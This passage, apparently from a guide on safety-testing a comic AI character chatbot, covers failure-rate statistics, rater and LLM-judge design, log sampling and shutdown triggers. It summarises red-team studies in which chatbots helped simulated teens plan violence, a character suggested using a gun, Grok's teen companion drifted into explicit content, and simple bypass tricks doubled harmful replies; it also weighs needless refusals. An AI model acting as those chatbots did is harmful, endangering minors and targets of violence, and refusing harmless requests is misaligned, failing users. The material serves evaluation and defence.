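To find out where the character's failures come from, a developer needs to compare it with the plain model on both real and invented targets. On real targets, the character fails on 7 per cent of prompts and the plain model on 2 per cent, so the character adds 5 percentage points. The invented targets are needed to rule out the possibility that the character is careless about everything. It adds half a point there, so most of the trouble lies in how it handles real targets, and the developer can leave the rest of its mischief alone. If the character had broken the rule 24 times on invented targets too, a better way of spotting real places would fix very little.

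The needless refusals matter too. A new prompt that cuts the failures from 28 to 5 but raises the needless refusals from 36 to 200 has mostly made the badger refuse harmless requests.

### How far to trust the numbers

A different set of 400 prompts would have produced slightly different counts. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two failure rates would typically vary by chance:

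√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 400) ≈ 0.0146

Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval around the difference of 5 runs from roughly 2 to 8 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the developer can't yet say whether the character adds a small problem or a fairly large one. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt can narrow the interval. If every prompt that made the plain model fail also made the character fail, the interval would shrink to about 3 to 7 points.

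Even if the character passes all 300 trials in a test, we can't confidently rule out a failure rate of around 1 per cent, because a character with that rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 clean trials, which is feasible if the test is automated. Wei, Zhang and Tyson, in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 platforms using 5,000 questions in 16 categories.

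All this assumes that the trials are independent. Testing three hundred rewordings of one synagogue prompt shows a lot about how the character handles that prompt, but little about how it handles prompts about railway stations. Rewordings are still worth testing because users reword their prompts. In a November 2026 test of ChatGPT with simulated child users, simple bypass techniques doubled the share of harmful responses from 41 to 82 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

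Nor does a failure rate on test prompts predict the rate among ordinary users, most of whom will never try anything so awkward.

### Who scores the replies

At least three people should judge each reply against the written rule without knowing which version of the prompt produced it. Other people, preferably fans of this sort of comedy, should judge whether it is funny. The share of funny replies should exclude any that break the rule, because otherwise vicious replies could raise the character's score.

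Raters will disagree about the difficult cases. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks, faced this problem when it tested 11 chatbots on conversations that might lead towards violent extremism. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, says that a model failed a conversation if most of the human judges failed it. The foundation used a majority because people disagree about where harm begins.

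A majority vote is reasonable for that purpose, but it can hide the reactions a comedy developer most needs to know about. If two raters find a synagogue joke harmless and the only Jewish rater finds it menacing, the joke passes. The developer should therefore recruit several raters from each group the character is likely to mention and report their scores separately. One rater per group isn't enough, because members of a group often disagree about jokes that mock it. These raters should be paid properly and free to stop, since the work consists of reading insults about themselves.

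People can't read every reply each time somebody edits the prompt, so a language model will do much of the scoring. Its rate of agreement with human raters can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose people find 50 rule-breaking replies among 1,000. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with them 95 per cent of the time. A better judge might flag 40 replies, 30 of them correctly. It would agree with people 97 per cent of the time but still miss two in every five failures. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.65 for this judge and zero for the one that flagged nothing.

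Above all, the developer should check the share of failures the judge misses in each of the table's four rows. A judge can make the character look worse than it is by counting Grimble's evasions as compliance, as the judge in Luz de Araujo's study did with Michael Scott's, or better than it is by passing anything said in a silly voice. Either mistake distorts the test's comparison.

### Long conversations

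A single prompt can't show how a character will behave after an hour of conversation. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) proposes a method for testing ordinary and companion chatbots in sustained conversations, where users can try out ideas and share grievances in private. Published results are mixed. In Luz de Araujo's experiment, models playing characters refused more harmful questions as the conversation went on. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes a study in which mainstream models' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of conversations to 2.1 at the end. The kind of conversation probably matters, since a user who repeatedly brings up the same grievance gives the model far more to agree with than one who asks for recipes.

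A developer can make the same matched requests at the first, tenth and fiftieth turns of a conversation, with some users chatting harmlessly in between and others gradually getting angrier. Failures within one conversation tend to occur together, so the developer should count each conversation as one trial when calculating the margin of error. The number of bad replies is also worth recording. In its test of Character.AI, ParentsTogether Action counted each harmful reply as one instance, however many sentences it contained.

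### Common Sense Media's test of Grok

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates products for families, tested Grok, including the red panda, from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Its testers opened accounts for users aged 13 to 17, some with false ages, and tried the app, the website and the public account on X. They used the free and paid versions, with Kids Mode on and off, and avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know. They rated the risk "unacceptable".

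Good Rudi is the only companion that the app offers to users who admit to being under 18. In prolonged conversations he took on the adult companions' voices and moved into explicit sexual content and erotic role-play, even with Kids Mode enabled. A model can drift in what it writes, but separate software produces the voice, and a developer can lock the voice to the account. The fault was therefore probably in the product as well as the model, and a test that looked only at text would have missed the change of voice.

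Some of the findings concern comedy directly. In Kids Mode, Grok told a joke about obese people when a 14-year-old's test account asked for one, and Good Rudi treated racist humour as amusing. When testers joked about harming themselves, Grok joked along and didn't try to find out how serious they were. Common Sense Media also found the account on X looser than the app, with a "humor first, safety later" approach. The X account should be the stricter of the two, because strangers can see its replies.

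The assessment gives examples of Good Rudi drifting in long conversations, but not how many such conversations the testers held or in how many he drifted. A developer therefore can't tell from it whether this happens to one user in five or one in five hundred. For a companion aimed at teenagers, though, one confirmed case is enough to justify taking it offline for repairs.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests

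In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test how ten chatbots responded to users who seemed to be planning violence. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that two prompts suggested the user had violence in mind and two more asked for practical help, such as a map of a school. The testers ran each combination twice and collected 720 responses.

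Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots enabled violence about three-quarters of the time and discouraged it in 12 per cent of cases. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 per cent of the time, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, while Claude refused in 49 of 72 cases.

Only one of the ten chatbots is known to have been playing a fictional character. On Character.AI, the testers talked to Gojo Satoru, a sorcerer from the Japanese series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Perplexity and Meta AI gave practical help more readily, but Character.AI stood out for encouraging violence, which it did in seven cases. When asked how to punish a health insurance executive, Gojo told the user to find the man and use his "technique", meaning his magic, then added, "If you don't have a technique, you can use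 a gun." The reply moved from cartoon violence to real violence in a single sentence. The site's filter notice appeared only after the user could already see that line.

Character.AI also suggested physically attacking a real politician the user disliked. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the politician was a named senator. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* adds that the chatbot gave the address of a real party headquarters and joked about "a little raid". A comic panda character could easily have made the same joke.

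OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said the testers had used an older model. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company has since gone bankrupt.

The test didn't include the same model without Gojo, so it can't show how much of the encouragement came from the character and how much from the model or a weak filter. The published accounts also don't mention innocent users asking the same final questions, so a chatbot that refused to answer those questions for anyone would have scored well. The 72 responses per chatbot came from only 18 scenarios, and even if they are treated as independent, Claude's refusal rate of 68 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. These limits don't make Gojo's reply acceptable, but they mean the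 seven cases can't be used to estimate what playing a character adds.

### Sampling the logs

Users will soon try things that no tester thought of, so staff should read a random sample of conversations every week. The sample should include drafts that the filter blocked, because a rise in bad drafts gives warning before bad lines start to reach users.

A random sample is a poor way to find what the filter misses, though. In the worked example, the fast filter missed 200 bad turns among the roughly 988,000 it didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 of those to find one. Reviewers will find more by reading the turns where misses are likely. If 20,000 turns mention a real target alongside some kind of harm, and 150 of the misses are among them, reading 1,000 of those turns should turn up seven or eight. The random sample is still needed to estimate the overall rate of bad turns,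 which the targeted sample would greatly overstate.

Some flagged conversations will suggest that a user is planning violence, and somebody has to decide in advance when to call the police. OpenAI had banned the person who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but judged that her conversations didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. She opened a second account. Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the company's safety team had recommended contacting the police. A small comedy company won't have a safety team, so its plan should at least name the person who decides whether to contact them.

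### Complaints from people who aren't users

Companies usually build their reporting systems for customers. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists better user reporting among the changes made by the companion app Chai. Common Sense Media found that even Grok's users had few effective ways to report harmful content or ask for a human review. The people in the jokes often have no account. A football club or a finance minister can still get a company's attention through the press or a prosecutor, but an ordinary office worker can't.

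A man the character has joked about needs a complaint form that works without an account and accepts a screenshot, which is probably all he has. Screenshots are easy to fake, so staff should search the logs for the reply and try to reproduce it, but they can take down a public post while they check. The company can stop the character from joking about him without telling him who asked for the joke. It should keep any list of blocked names short and private, because a list of people who have complained about abuse would be useful to their abusers.

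Removal times should depend on what the post does. A workable target would be one hour for a post that threatens or urges violence against a real person or place, and the same day for one that degrades a private person or the dead. Disputed satire about a politician can wait a few days for review. Time should count from when the complaint arrives, not from when somebody opens it. X missed these targets with the football posts that were still visible a day later.

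### Age limits

When Common Sense Media tested Grok, the website didn't ask users' ages, and the app accepted any date of birth they entered. It also ignored clues such as talk of teachers and homework. A vulgar character should be off by default and available only to adults, with a stronger check than a typed date. If a supposed adult mentions homework, the software can switch to the plain assistant until it has checked the user's age again. A developer with a child-friendly version should give it a different face and separate instructions, so that a long conversation can't drift from one character into the other.

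Developers need to test the safeguards as much as the jokes. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in 2026, and found that some protections had got worse. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived.

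### Switching off one character

A company that can stop its panda only by shutting down the whole app will hesitate too long. Each character should have its own off switch that blocks new conversations, ends those in progress, and moves users to the plain assistant with a short explanation. Someone must have the authority to use it on weekends, since the football posts appeared on a Sunday.

Whoever removes a character also has to remove its copies. When the CCDH report came out, Futurism found characters based on mass murderers still freely available on Character.AI, although the company had promised sweeping safety changes.

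In the worked example, 290 bad turns in every million get past both filters, so shutting the character down after one bad line would keep it off permanently. The shutdown triggers proposed below depend on how serious the failure is.

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The character gives a working method against a real target, or keeps joking after a user states a plan | Switches it off at once |
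| It urges violence against a real person or place | Blocks jokes about that target, and switches it off if testers can reproduce the fault with other targets |
| The weekly sample contains far more bad drafts than usual | Returns to the last version that passed the matched test |
| A real attack or disaster is in the news | Bars jokes about it for a time |

The company should decide beforehand what number counts as "far more than usual". At the assumed rate of 0.2 per cent, a weekly sample of 2,000 drafts would contain about four that break the rule, and would contain ten or more by chance only about once in 120 weeks. If the true rate tripled, the sample would reach ten in roughly three weeks out of four. Ten is therefore a sensible trigger for a company that can accept a false alarm every couple of years.

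Before the character returns, the testers should add the request that caused the trouble to the matched test, along with versions that name other real targets and one that names an invented target.
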